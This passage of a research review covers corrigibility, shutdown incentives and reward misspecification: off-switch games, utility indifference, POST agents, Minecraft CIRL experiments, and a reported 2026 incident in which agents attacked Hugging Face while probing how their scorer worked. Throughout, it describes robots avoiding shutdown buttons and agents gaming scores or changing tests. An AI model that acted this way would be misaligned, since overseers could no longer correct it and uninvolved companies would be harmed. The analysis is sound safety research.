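Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, apply the same idea to full demonstrations. Twelve people guided an arm with a cup from a shelf to just above a table, past a laptop. R's formula had terms for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop, and R estimated θ and β together. The researchers tried four cases:

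| What people demonstrated | In R's formula? | What R inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Stay away from the laptop | Yes | The right reward with little noise, in 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Stay away from the person | No | No clear favourite, and a lot of noise |
| Stay away from the person, with the person standing elsewhere | No | "Avoid the laptop" with little noise, in some demonstrations |
| Stay close to the table | Yes | Nothing clear from a single demonstration, but the right reward from all 12 |

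In the third case, R missed its error because some of the paths that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop. Other participants took a short path near the laptop, and R could not explain those paths well. With all 12 demonstrations, R still favored the laptop as the explanation, but with much less confidence than in the first case.

The fourth case was a false alarm. Under R's formula, the best path drops to the table immediately and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so their demonstrations looked noisy even though R had the right feature.

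Bobu and colleagues consider R's failure to detect some errors in its reward model perhaps the biggest limitation of their method. They expect such failures to be more common with richer reward formulas, because some hypothesis will then explain almost any single demonstration, and R would need many varied demonstrations to detect the error. This complicates Milli and colleagues' advice to give R more features rather than fewer, because the extra features make it harder for R to detect that one is still missing.

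### What R should conclude from a poor fit

Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a wrong reward formula from a wrong model of the human. Both errors make H look noisy, but they should have opposite effects on whether R defers.

Suppose the slow-route robot estimates β instead of assuming it is 1. When H's choices split 55 to 45, the best estimate is about 5, and the odds that H dislikes speed are then about 7 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1. This makes R much less overconfident, but R also expects H's answers to be less reliable, so it has less incentive to defer to H about the icy pass. With even odds on the two hypotheses, that incentive, Δ, is 0.23 at β = 1 and only 0.05 at β = 5. If the poor fit is due to a term missing from R's formula, R should ask H more, but attributing the poor fit to H's errors gives it less reason to ask.

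R's response to the warning matters as much as the warning. In Milli and colleagues' test, R responds by obeying. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person on a shared task could stop and ask for clarification, while an assistive robot could discard the correction and carry on. Discarding it is reasonable when someone nudges a cup sideways, but discarding a shutdown order that makes no sense to R would repeat the error of Carey's faulty robot.

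### Treating the written reward as evidence

R can also doubt its reward before H objects to anything. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that R treat the reward its designers wrote as evidence about the reward they intended. In the paper's example, a designer, Alice, expects her robot to cross grass and dirt on its way to a target, and writes a reward that favours dirt. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the reward literally will drive straight through it.

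The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind. The probability that they write a given reward is proportional to exp(V/β), where V is the true reward a robot would collect in that environment by following the written one, and β measures how error-prone the designers are. Alice's environment contains no lava, so V is the same whether she hates lava or doesn't mind it. After seeing her written reward, R is therefore as unsure about lava as it was before.

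Uncertainty alone doesn't keep R out of the lava. Suppose R thinks a square of lava could be worth −10, 0 or 10, with equal probability, and a shortcut across one such square saves 4 steps that each have a penalty of 1. The average value of the lava is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut, just as the literal robot does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the method with risk-averse planning. If R plans for the worst case, the shortcut is worth 6 less than the long way round, so R avoids it.

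In tests on small grid worlds, this robot avoided lava even when the designer had built no lava detector and the robot had to work from raw sensor readings. In another test, one sensor read some squares as grass while another read them as the target, a combination that had never occurred in training. The robot went to a square that both sensors read as the target.

This approach could help with some of the earlier examples. In the budget example, designers who tested R only between (1, 9) and (5, 5) would have seen its reward work well. A cautious robot that knew they had tested only this range would have a reason not to go past (5, 5), provided it could consider that y might matter. But the method assumes that the written reward is roughly right for the situations the designers had in mind, and that R can tell when it has left them. If R's sensors can't distinguish lava from dirt, it has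 no reason to be careful when it reaches lava.

### Asking about what people left unclear

Sometimes R has the right features but people don't show how much each one matters. Someone who concentrates on keeping a coffee cup upright may unintentionally vary how far it passes from a laptop. R then infers that the laptop doesn't matter. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use variation between demonstrations to look for this error. If people attend to a feature, its value should be similar in each demonstration. If the value varies a lot, they either don't care about the feature or weren't paying attention, so R names the feature and asks for new demonstrations.

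In simulations with a robot arm, R received 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two features, and then up to five more. R generally improved its learned reward faster by asking about the features that varied than by asking about random ones, and it did nearly as well as when the researchers told it which features people had neglected.

Merker and colleagues then had 12 people teach a real robot arm under three conditions. The arm asked for more demonstrations without comment, showed what it had learned so far before asking, or named the feature it was unsure about. On a normalised scale, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the arm named the feature, but got worse by 0.018 when it asked without comment and by 0.016 when it showed what it had learned. People who watched the arm often misjudged which feature it had got wrong.

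Most of this gain depended on how R used the new demonstrations. When it named a feature, it gave the new demonstrations more weight as evidence about that feature and less as evidence about the others. Without this weighting, the reward got worse by 0.017 even when R had named the feature. When all three conditions used the same weighting, they no longer differed significantly. Naming the feature also didn't significantly reduce the participants' workload, and only five of the 12 preferred it.

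The arm in this study always named the right feature, so the study tested how people respond to the question, not whether R can work out which feature to ask about. More importantly, R can ask only about features it has, so a robot with no term for distance from people will never ask whether that distance matters.

### Two actions that R cannot tell apart

Carey describes an error that Milli and colleagues' test does not detect. In each round, H can order a good action, a⁺, or a bad one, a⁻. R's model of the world represents both as a single action, a, and whenever R decides to perform a, it does a⁻. H orders a⁺ every time, but R records the order as a, which is what it predicted, so it concludes that its model is perfect. After the ten rounds of obedience, R does a⁻ repeatedly, and the losses can grow without limit.

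More data won't help R detect the error, because R treats every further order for a⁺ as more evidence that H wants a. Even if H repeats the order in protest, R takes it for approval. If a⁺ is shutting down, R can ignore shutdown orders forever while believing it is doing what H asked.

Milli and colleagues designed their test to find missing reward features, and Carey's robot has a different fault. But Carey argues that a system that can detect some errors remains incorrigible with respect to the others. The other methods have the same limitation, since they also rely on a difference that R can observe. H can see the difference between a⁺ and a⁻, so a person who compared the orders with the results would find the error at once.

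### Errors that leave a trace in H's behaviour

R can detect an error from H's behaviour only if no value of θ, together with R's human model, explains what R sees H do. Several of the earlier robots would never have received such a warning:

| Error | What R sees | Does it leave a trace? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign in Carey's game | Orders that look like mistakes whatever θ is | Yes |
| No term for safety on the roads | 70% slow trips instead of 73% | Barely |
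| Backwards paperclip scale | Two staples, as R expects from an H with a low θ | No |
| No term for the 40-item limit | Two staples, with or without the limit | No |
| Wrong discount factor | H avoids the detour, as if H disliked it | No |
| a⁺ and a⁻ treated as one action | The order R predicted | No |

The robot with the backwards scale predicts H perfectly and goes wrong only when it acts. If R assumes the wrong discount factor, it predicts H well only because the false reward it infers compensates for its mistake about H's patience. Skalse and Abate's results on discounting concern false rewards that explain H's behaviour exactly, so R could not detect them by checking how well its model fits that behaviour.

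New situations can reveal errors that familiar ones don't. Suppose the slow-route robot has seen 14 slow trips and 6 fast ones, and H then refuses the icy pass eight times in a row. Eight refusals have a probability of about 1 in 36,000 if H dislikes speed. They are plausible if H likes speed, but the 14 slow trips are not. Neither hypothesis explains both the trips and the refusals, so R could work out that its formula is missing something. However, R would see the refusals only if it asked H, and it has stopped asking by then.

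## Whether a built-in shutdown override solves the problem

Designers can't rely on a robot to notice that its reward model is wrong, so Carey suggests taking the shutdown decision away from it. He proposes a shutdown module, a piece of code small and simple enough to verify rigorously, that stops R even if programmers have made large mistakes elsewhere. The module would stop even the robot that confuses a⁺ with a⁻, because R wouldn't have to understand the order. But Carey's remaining games show that R might still have reasons to avoid the module.

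### Four requirements

Carey judges his robots by a list from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. A corrigible R should have:

- an incentive to shut down if H presses the shutdown button
- no incentive to prevent H from pressing it
- no incentive to press it itself or get someone else to press it
- an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.

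Soares and colleagues add that R should otherwise pursue its ordinary goal, because a machine that did nothing could meet the other requirements.

The faulty robot with the sign error breaks the first requirement when it ignores H's order. Carey then adds an override and varies what R can do about it:

| Game | What the faulty robot does when θ is 1 | Value to H | What R lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
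| No override | Ignores the order | −1.05 | An incentive to obey |
| Override | Shuts down | 0.9 or more | |
| Override, with a way around the button | Avoids the button | −1.05 | Willingness to leave the button alone and to build obedient agents |
| Large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as do the correct robots | 0 | Willingness to stay on |
| Indifference, avoiding the button loses a little | Shuts down | 0.9 or more | |
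| Indifference, avoiding the button earns a little | Avoids the button | Negative | Willingness to leave the button alone and to build obedient agents |

### An order that R cannot refuse

With the override, R always obeys a shutdown order in the button state and otherwise chooses as before. H can order a′ first and shutdown second. The correct robots take a′, which is worth 1, while the faulty ones take a, reach the button state and shut down, which is worth 0. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

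Carey needed only to show that some policy gives H more than zero. H can get 1.45, the same as in a game where the faulty robot obeys. To do so, H recommends action a when θ is 0 and orders a shutdown only when θ is 1 and a faulty robot takes action a.

### A way around the button

Now suppose R can collect the same reward by a route that avoids the button state. The faulty robot believes H would order a shutdown only by mistake, with probability ε/3. With ε at 0.01, passing through the button state lowers its expected reward of 28 by about 0.09. It therefore takes the other route, and would do so even if that route reduced its reward by up to 0.09. The override never operates, and H loses 50 when θ is 1.

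A robot with the correct formula has the opposite incentive, to keep the button within reach. After H recommends a, it still assigns a small probability to θ being 1 and H having made a mistake. A second order at the button could prevent a loss of 50, which raises the robot's expected reward by roughly 0.2, while the risk of a mistaken shutdown lowers it by less than 0.01. R avoids the button because of the same sign error that makes the button necessary.

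### Paying R to shut down

Designers could try to make R accept shutdown by adding a reward for it. Soares and colleagues prove that if this reward is too low, R has an incentive to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and if it is too high, R has an incentive to get the button pressed.

Suppose R earns 10 if it stays on and c if it shuts down, and there is a 50% chance that H presses the button. R can give up 1 of its reward for staying on to lower that chance to 10%. It expects 5 + 0.5c if it leaves the button alone and 8.1 + 0.1c if it interferes, so it interferes if c is below 7.75. If R could instead give up 1 to raise the chance to 90%, it would do so if c were above 10.25. R therefore leaves the button alone when c is between 7.75 and 10.25. If R has to give up only 0.1 to interfere, this range shrinks to between about 9.78 and 10.03.

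The reward therefore has to be close to what R expects from staying on, which in Carey's game differs between robots. The faulty robot expects 28, while a correct one can expect at most 2. A reward large enough to make the faulty robot shut down will also make the correct ones shut down, so H gets nothing from any of them. Soares and colleagues add that a robot rewarded for being shut down but unable to reach the button might deliberately do harm so that people press it.

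### Utility indifference

Armstrong's *utility indifference* tries to solve this by giving each robot a reward for shutting down equal to what that robot would have expected from staying on. In Carey's simple version, designers set this reward to what R expects once it reaches the button state. The faulty robot then expects 28 there whether or not H shuts it down, so it no longer expects to lose reward from a mistaken order.

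Whether R goes to the button state, where H can shut it down, depends on how avoiding the button affects R's reward. If avoiding it lowers R's reward by 0.01, R expects 27.99 from doing so and goes to the button state. If avoiding it raises R's reward by 0.01, R expects 28.01 and stays away. This 0.02 difference in R's reward changes H's result in the bad case from 0 to −50. Carey thinks a small gain is just as realistic as a small loss, because R might find another use for the resources in the button.

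Designers could include this gain in the reward for shutting down, so that R's expected reward is the same whether it shuts down or avoids shutdown altogether. But a robot that maximizes expected reward would then have two equally good actions, and its reward wouldn't determine which it takes. Carey considers having R defer to H whenever there is a tie, but shutting down always ties with R's best alternative, so R would defer in every button state and whenever its actions affected the chance of shutdown. This would remove much of the reason for letting R make decisions.

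Soares and colleagues analyse a fuller version that adjusts the reward for every action R could take before H decides about the button. This version removes any incentive for R to give something up just to change the chance of a shutdown, but it has two other problems.

One problem is that R won't make even a small effort to keep other machines obedient. Suppose R writes software for construction machinery, and making the machines stop on command would lower its reward from 10 to 9.99. If H presses the button and the machines don't stop, the shutdown reward is −1,000. But the adjustment adds 1,010, so R still expects 10 without the feature and leaves it out.

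The other problem is that R behaves as if H will never press the button. Suppose R gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If R only watches, it expects 5. If it arranges for the button to be pressed whenever the coin lands tails, the coin must be heads when the button isn't pressed, so R expects 10. The adjustment gives R the same expected reward when the button is pressed, so R has an incentive to cause its own shutdown after bad luck. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this, but that the problem with other machines is harder. *The Veto Variable* still lists stable indifference to correction as unsolved.

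### What a verified module would have to do

Carey concludes that a shutdown module has to override R's actions, that R must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it, and that R should have some small incentive to keep it. These conditions have to hold even if the reward formula, the prior or the set of actions is wrong. He thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL.

Verifying the module's code can establish that the module stops R when H gives the order, but not that R will leave the module alone, because R derives its incentives from its own formula, which may be wrong. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) comes closer to what Carey asks for, with a safety layer that designers can add to any agent that maximises utility. Holtman proves that the layer removes the agent's incentive to resist changes to its goals, and that agents develop an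 incentive to protect the layer's key elements. The proof covers a large set of "non-hostile universes", which contain no forces strong enough to break the layer.

### What an override gives up

A robot that has to obey H will also obey H's mistakes. Suppose H makes the wrong decision about shutdown with probability m, whether R should stop or carry on. In Carey's game, mistaken shutdowns lower the average payoff by m, because half the time θ is 0 and R would have earned 2. If a fraction f of robots is faulty, the override adds 25f(1 − m), because half of the faulty robots would otherwise cause a loss of 50, and H stops them with probability 1 − m. H is better off with the override than with no button if m is below 20% when one robot in 100 is faulty, or below about 2.4% when one in 1,000 is.

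A rule that R must always ask first would give up more than Carey's override, which lets R work without asking until H tells it to stop. Under the stricter rule, R would have to ask even when it rightly judges that it can do better alone, as in the example with the files.

Garber and colleagues point out that the payoffs in such a game may leave out some of H's preferences, so a robot that avoids shutdown to maximise those payoffs may still be a concern. They leave designers to weigh deference against payoff for each use.

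H must also be willing to use the override. Conitzer (2026) notes in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that people may be bad at judging whether to shut an AI down and may be tempted to leave it running because it is useful to them.

### Leaving early and late shutdown unranked

Indifference is hard to maintain because any small change in what R expects can break the tie. But people sometimes have no preference between two options and still have none after a small change to either. If someone can't decide between becoming a nurse or a pilot, an extra pound a year for pilots won't settle it.

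*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training robots to have this kind of gap in their preferences. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. Such a robot prefers making 90 paperclips to making 50 if it shuts down at the same time in both cases, but has no preference between shutting down early and late, however many paperclips it would make in each case.

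Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, leads R to maximise its expected reward while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. Suppose R can give up 1 unit of reward to make a late shutdown more likely. R ignores the change in likelihood and would have 1 unit less no matter when it shuts down, so it keeps the unit. R would do the same however large the rewards of a longer trajectory were, and so would a robot that overestimates those rewards because of a sign error. The result also doesn't require R to be uncertain about its reward.

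The argument covers only robots that would have to give something up to avoid shutdown. If avoiding the button earned R a little more whenever R shut down, as in Carey's last game, R would still seem to have a reason to avoid the button. R presumably also wouldn't give anything up to repair a broken button. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* argues only that POST will "plausibly" keep agents from spending resources to resist shutdown.

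Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that POST makes robots less useful. He discusses the robots in *Towards shutdownable agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), which are trained to choose a trajectory length at random and then do as well as possible for that length. Suppose R can collect 1 coin on a short trajectory and 100 on a long one. If R picks each length half the time, it averages 50.5 coins, when it could get 100 by always picking the long one. By the measure Cullen and colleagues use, R is still perfectly useful, because it collects as many coins as possible for each length. They acknowledge that this differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness.

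### Ranking deference above the task

Another approach gives R a strong preference for deferring that doesn't depend on what R thinks of its plan. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the single reward with five terms, from the heaviest weight to the lightest:

1. deferring to H
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
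5. doing the task.

R gets +1 in the deference term if it waits for H's approval and −1 if it acts without asking or switches itself off. Bypassing H therefore loses it twice the weight on deference, α₁. The weights have to satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅,

where B is the largest possible size of the task reward. This makes the loss larger than anything R could gain from the other terms. Carey's faulty robot expects at most 54 from its task, so if B is at least 54, the sign error doesn't affect whether R waits. In a single round of the partially observable off-switch game, Nayebi proves that the best policy is always to defer, even if H makes mistakes. R can also send H messages in this version, which can reduce what it loses by always deferring.

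The guarantee is weaker over many rounds. Nayebi's multi-round theorem requires each safety term's margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the last weight multiplied by B. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects is smaller than α₄, which is less than 2/9 of that sum. The conditions can therefore hold only if the discount factor γ is below 1/10, so that R values a reward one step away at less than a tenth of the same reward now. Few robots that plan ahead would discount this steeply.

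Nayebi allows for errors in what R learns about the five terms, but the upper bound on the probability of a safety failure grows in proportion to those errors, so training still has to make them small. A sign error in the deference term would reward R for bypassing H, just as a sign error in the task did for Carey's robot. However, a rule about waiting for approval is much easier to check than a model of everything H wants, and Carey was looking for this kind of simplicity.

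Nayebi proves that R can be corrigible and still leave H worse off, for example if H approves harmful actions. To show that H benefits, Nayebi has to assume that H switches R off whenever H expects this to be better than letting R act, and that switching R off is itself safe.

Benavoli and colleagues include a shutdown instruction in the message H sends to R, and require H's preferences about shutdown to be independent of H's preferences about the task. They also rank shutdown above the task, so no amount of task reward can outweigh it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that this works only if the surrounding systems can cope with R stopping. It argues that regulators shouldn't rely on an agent's cooperation at all, and should require outside controls as well as limits on the agent's actions that are in place before anyone needs to stop it.

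### Making shutdown the goal

Another proposal drops the requirement that R shouldn't want to be shut down. Goldstein and Robinson suggest building robots whose goal is to be shut down, since shutdown is easier to define than most other goals (*Shutdown-seeking AI*, 2024). A robot that could reach its own shutdown button would press it and do nothing else. Conitzer adds a secondary goal of being helpful, which R pursues if it can't shut itself down. Alternatively, people could promise to shut R down in return for good work.

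In Carey's game, a large reward for shutting down made the correct robots useless because they could all reach the button. Here, designers would keep the button out of reach of any robot that isn't yet dangerous. Conitzer shows that this would prevent dangerous robots from being built, given four assumptions:

- Any robot capable enough to be dangerous could also have shut itself down at a lower level of capability.
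- People increase capabilities gradually enough to test a robot at that lower level first.
- That robot shuts itself down immediately.
- People then stop building more capable ones.

Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong, and doubts that people would stop. They might instead make shutdown harder and try again. R also might not find out how to shut itself down until people depend on it. Like the other proposals, this one requires R to pursue the goal its designers intended, and Conitzer notes that training may produce a robot that only appears to do so.

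### Whether shutdown has to be independent of the reward

Thorstad doubts that designers need to accept such losses in usefulness. He discusses Thornley's earlier theorem that a robot will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. The theorem assumes, among other things, that R cares about the results of interfering with the button but not about the interference itself. Thorstad objects that the theorem describes a robot that nobody has yet asked to stop. A dog may want to eat something it finds on a walk but still drop it when told to. Similarly, a shutdown request could convince R that continuing risks a disaster, so that it now prefers to stop. Thorstad takes this to be the lesson of CIRL, and adds that a robot that cares about people's wishes would also mind disobeying them.

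Thorstad argues that to rule this out, one would have to assume that R is badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state them emphatically. Carey's faulty robot is confused in this way, since no request gives it a reason to stop, however often H repeats it. Thorstad's reply therefore works for robots that can think of a reason why H might want them to stop. Carey wants a separate module for robots that can't, and neither author estimates how common those would be.

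## What experiments and incidents with working systems show

Most of the evidence so far comes from proofs, worked examples and small simulations. The robot-arm experiments came closest to testing Carey's worry, because the researchers deliberately left a term out of R's formula. But the experiments measured the path the arm took, not whether it would let people switch it off.

Larger systems can show whether anyone can build a robot that plays a CIRL game of realistic size and how much harm a wrong reward does in practice. The evidence on harm comes mainly from language models, which developers mostly train without CIRL.

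### A CIRL game in Minecraft

Earlier researchers solved CIRL games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues' *AssistanceZero* solves one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. H and R build a house together in Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. The reward parameter θ is the plan of the house, which assigns one of ten block types (counting air) to each position in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. Only H can see the plan. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

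R can't keep a separate probability for each possible house, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict which type of block belongs at each position, based on what R has seen so far. The network also predicts H's next action. R uses both predictions to search ahead through possible moves, as the program AlphaZero does in chess and Go. It averages the reward over its predictions, so it acts on its whole belief rather than a single guess.

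PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this task. A simulated H took about 200 building actions per house when working alone and 203 when working with an R trained by PPO. That R built 0% of the house. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. With the new algorithm, R built 27% of the house and H's actions fell to 158.

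The researchers also tried rewarding the PPO robot only for its own blocks, which gave it a clearer signal, but its share of the house rose from 2.2% to just 3.5%. They warn that this change could be dangerous. R earns 1 for a block that H places under the correct formula but nothing under the altered one, so R could gain by stopping H from building in order to place the block itself. The designers knowingly used the wrong reward because the right one was hard to learn from.

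### Comparison with other assistants

The researchers then compared the CIRL method with two methods that resemble the training of language models. One robot learned to predict H's next action without seeing the plan, much as code-completion tools do. The other started from the same predictions and learned to imitate an expert human assistant. With a more realistic simulated H, the results were:

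| R's training | Share of house R built | H's actions |
|---|---|---|
| No robot | | 245 |
| Predicting H | 2.3% | 240 |
| Imitating an expert | 2.9% | 241 |
| Solving the CIRL game | 26.0% | 179 |

The imitating robot learned from only nine recorded sessions of the expert, so more data might narrow the gap. The researchers did not test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, because people would have had to judge single moves, such as a step to the left, out of context.

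Sixteen people then built a house alone, with the imitating robot, with the CIRL robot and with a human expert. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the imitating robot 1.7, the CIRL robot 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the CIRL robot than alone. Several were impressed by how the CIRL robot learned from corrections. If someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break the other misplaced ones too.

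R treated these corrections as evidence about θ, as it should under CIRL. It could do so because its network gives some probability to every type of block at every position and so never rules out the true house, whereas Carey's faulty robot had no hypothesis under which H's order made sense. The Minecraft robot also had the correct reward formula, and the houses participants built were not in its training set but came from the same collection. The game has no shutdown order, and either player can undo a misplaced block. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the CIRL method can produce a useful assistant, but it doesn't test whether R stays corrigible when its reward formula is wrong.

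### When the model of the builder was wrong

The experiment does test errors in the human model. The researchers built eight models of H. Two of them pursue the reward almost optimally, and one of these is roughly the noisily rational model. Three imitate people, using 18 recorded sessions with five participants, who built alone in half of the sessions and with an expert's help in the rest. The remaining three combine imitation with planning. This table shows the best model of each imitating type, along with the two reward-seeking ones:

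| Human model | Prediction error | House complete after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Planning for reward | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

The prediction error is the cross-entropy, which for a given group of people equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence D plus a constant. If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the noisily rational model typically gave a person's actual next action a probability of about 1 in 200,000, while imitation with planning gave it about 1 in 7. Pure imitation predicted single actions slightly better, but its small errors accumulated and it built much more slowly than people do.

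The researchers trained a robot on each human model and tested it with all eight. Robots trained with the two reward-seeking models did worst, and those trained with the imitation and planning models did best. This matters for CIRL because much of its theory, including the off-switch game, assumes a noisily rational H. Hong and colleagues showed that small errors in the human model often do little harm, but a model this inaccurate is well outside the range where their result is reassuring.

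The only harm here was that the robot was less helpful, since the worst R can do in this game is waste moves. The cross-tests also used simulated people, so they don't show how much worse the other robots would have been with real people.

### What a learning algorithm can guarantee

The Minecraft results do not include a proof that R finds the best way to cooperate. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove guarantees for a simpler game of many rounds. In each round, H observes a preference θ, which can change between rounds, and takes an action. R sees the action and responds, and both players receive a reward between 0 and 1.

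They give efficient algorithms for both players, and compare the average reward per round with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. As the number of rounds T grows, the average approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that benchmark. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the shortfall below this level shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/4), or to 1/√T if the players agree on a code in advance. Cutting the shortfall to a tenth therefore takes 10,000 times as many rounds without a code and 100 times as many with one.

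No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% of the best possible result in every such game, unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Suppose H can ring one of two bells, and R can bring a tray of tea and coffee, a tray of coffee and juice, or a tray of juice and water. The best plan is to use one bell for the tea and coffee and the other for the juice and water, which covers all four drinks. With thousands of trays and dozens of bells, finding the best combination becomes intractable, and so does guaranteeing one that covers more than 63% as many drinks. R can therefore fall short of the best result even if H cooperates fully. This is a worst case, and many games will be easier.

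Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also assume that H's preferences don't respond to what the players do. Without this assumption, an adversary in one game with three preferences and two signals can hold the average reward to 1/2, although some fixed plan would have earned at least 2/3. People's preferences do change in response to the technology they use, but usually not in the way that hurts them most.

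These guarantees do not cover reward misspecification, because the robot observes the true reward after every round and so needs no reward formula that could be wrong. Standard CIRL doesn't allow the robot to observe the reward. The guarantees also require the human to follow the algorithm that the proof prescribes, which is a strong assumption about people.

### Language models trained on a score

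Developers mostly train language models on a fixed or learned reward, and the models hold no explicit belief about θ. *AssistanceZero* points out that training a model to produce highly rated single answers doesn't encourage it to stay unsure about what the user wants or to ask about it.

One proposal is to turn a conversation into a CIRL game in which messages are the actions and a written description of the task is θ. A language model would play H, and a second would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions, and fooling H wouldn't help it if the judge could detect the deception. But the judge would replace the reward formula and the simulated H would be the human model, so errors in either could still mislead the assistant.

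Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score without doing what its designers intended. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that the evaluation organisation METR saw models raise their scores by changing the tests or finding the answers used to check their work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* (2026), METR also found in 2025 that telling models not to do this had a negligible effect. A CIRL robot would treat such an instruction as evidence about H's reward, but for a model that has learned to pursue a score, the instruction doesn't change what earns the score.

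### Agents that tried to fool their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit a given software flaw and retrieve data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart then found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

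Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they didn't need the attack to get flags. But they thought the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they spent days looking for ways to trick it. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the flags the agents already had would have been enough.

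The score was a poor proxy for what OpenAI wanted, and the agents were also wrong about the score. Their uncertainty gave them a reason to seek information, as it does in CIRL, but they investigated what the scorer would accept rather than what people wanted. Uncertainty about a reward leads a system to defer to people only if it treats the reward as determined by what those people want.

Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reports that an agent that couldn't solve its task in the test got the same failing result whether it admitted this or the scorer caught it cheating. Brad Knox of the University of Texas and two co-authors point to this treatment of failure, which Knox thinks was probably one of the causes.

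Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and cheating escapes notice with probability p. Cheating is worth p and failing honestly is worth 0, so an agent gains by cheating whenever it has any chance of escaping notice. A penalty of c for getting caught lowers the value of cheating to p − (1 − p)c. Deterring cheating takes a penalty above about 0.11 when p is 10%, and above 9 when p is 90%. Agents that hide their cheating well therefore need much larger penalties to deter them, and a penalty also gives them more reason to hide it.

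The score also left out harm to other companies, an omission that Infosecurity Magazine lists among the conditions that favour this behaviour. In the overoptimisation theorem, an optimiser sacrifices whatever its proxy omits if doing so raises the proxy's value.

The incident is evidence that pursuing a wrong reward can harm people uninvolved in the task. It doesn't test CIRL, however, because the agents weren't trying to maximise H's reward under a belief about θ. Carey's robot disobeys because it misunderstands what H wants, but some of these agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway, so giving them more information about people's wishes might not have stopped them. A supporter of CIRL could reply that a robot trying to maximise H's reward would have stopped once it recognised that the attack was outside its task. That is plausible, but it assumes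 that developers can train a system to have that goal.

### How far the evidence reaches

Wijk and colleagues inferred the agents' motives largely from their written reasoning, which may not reveal what caused their behaviour. The investigators also had so much material that they relied on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it didn't intend to release. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

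It is also unclear how training produced these motives. The Decoder reports that METR, which has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, wants independent researchers to investigate this. An experiment by the AI company Anthropic gives more direct evidence. According to Financiarul, Anthropic deliberately and repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes in its training tasks. The model then became more willing to break rules in new simulations. In a simulated cyber exercise, it attacked systems outside its task to get the correct answers. A wrong reward in training can therefore affect behaviour well beyond the tasks where it was given.

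In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu blames the recent incidents on imperfect metrics. He sees no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape human control, and he recommends simpler metrics and narrower uses. A simpler metric will usually omit more of what people care about, but using a system more narrowly limits the damage it can do to whatever the metric omits.

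Results published in December 2026 suggest that the problem varies greatly between models. The security company Gray Swan tested leading models on 25 scenarios, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* (2026) gives their rates of reward hacking:

| Model | Rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

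Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments itself and controls their conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* (2026). The spread in rates suggests that developers can make reward hacking much rarer, although 25 scenarios cover few of the ways a score can be wrong. Even a low rate can produce many cases, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests. If 10,000 agents were given tasks like Gray Swan's, a rate of 0.8% would mean about 80 cases. The rate also doesn't show whether a model exploiting its score would stop if someone told it to.
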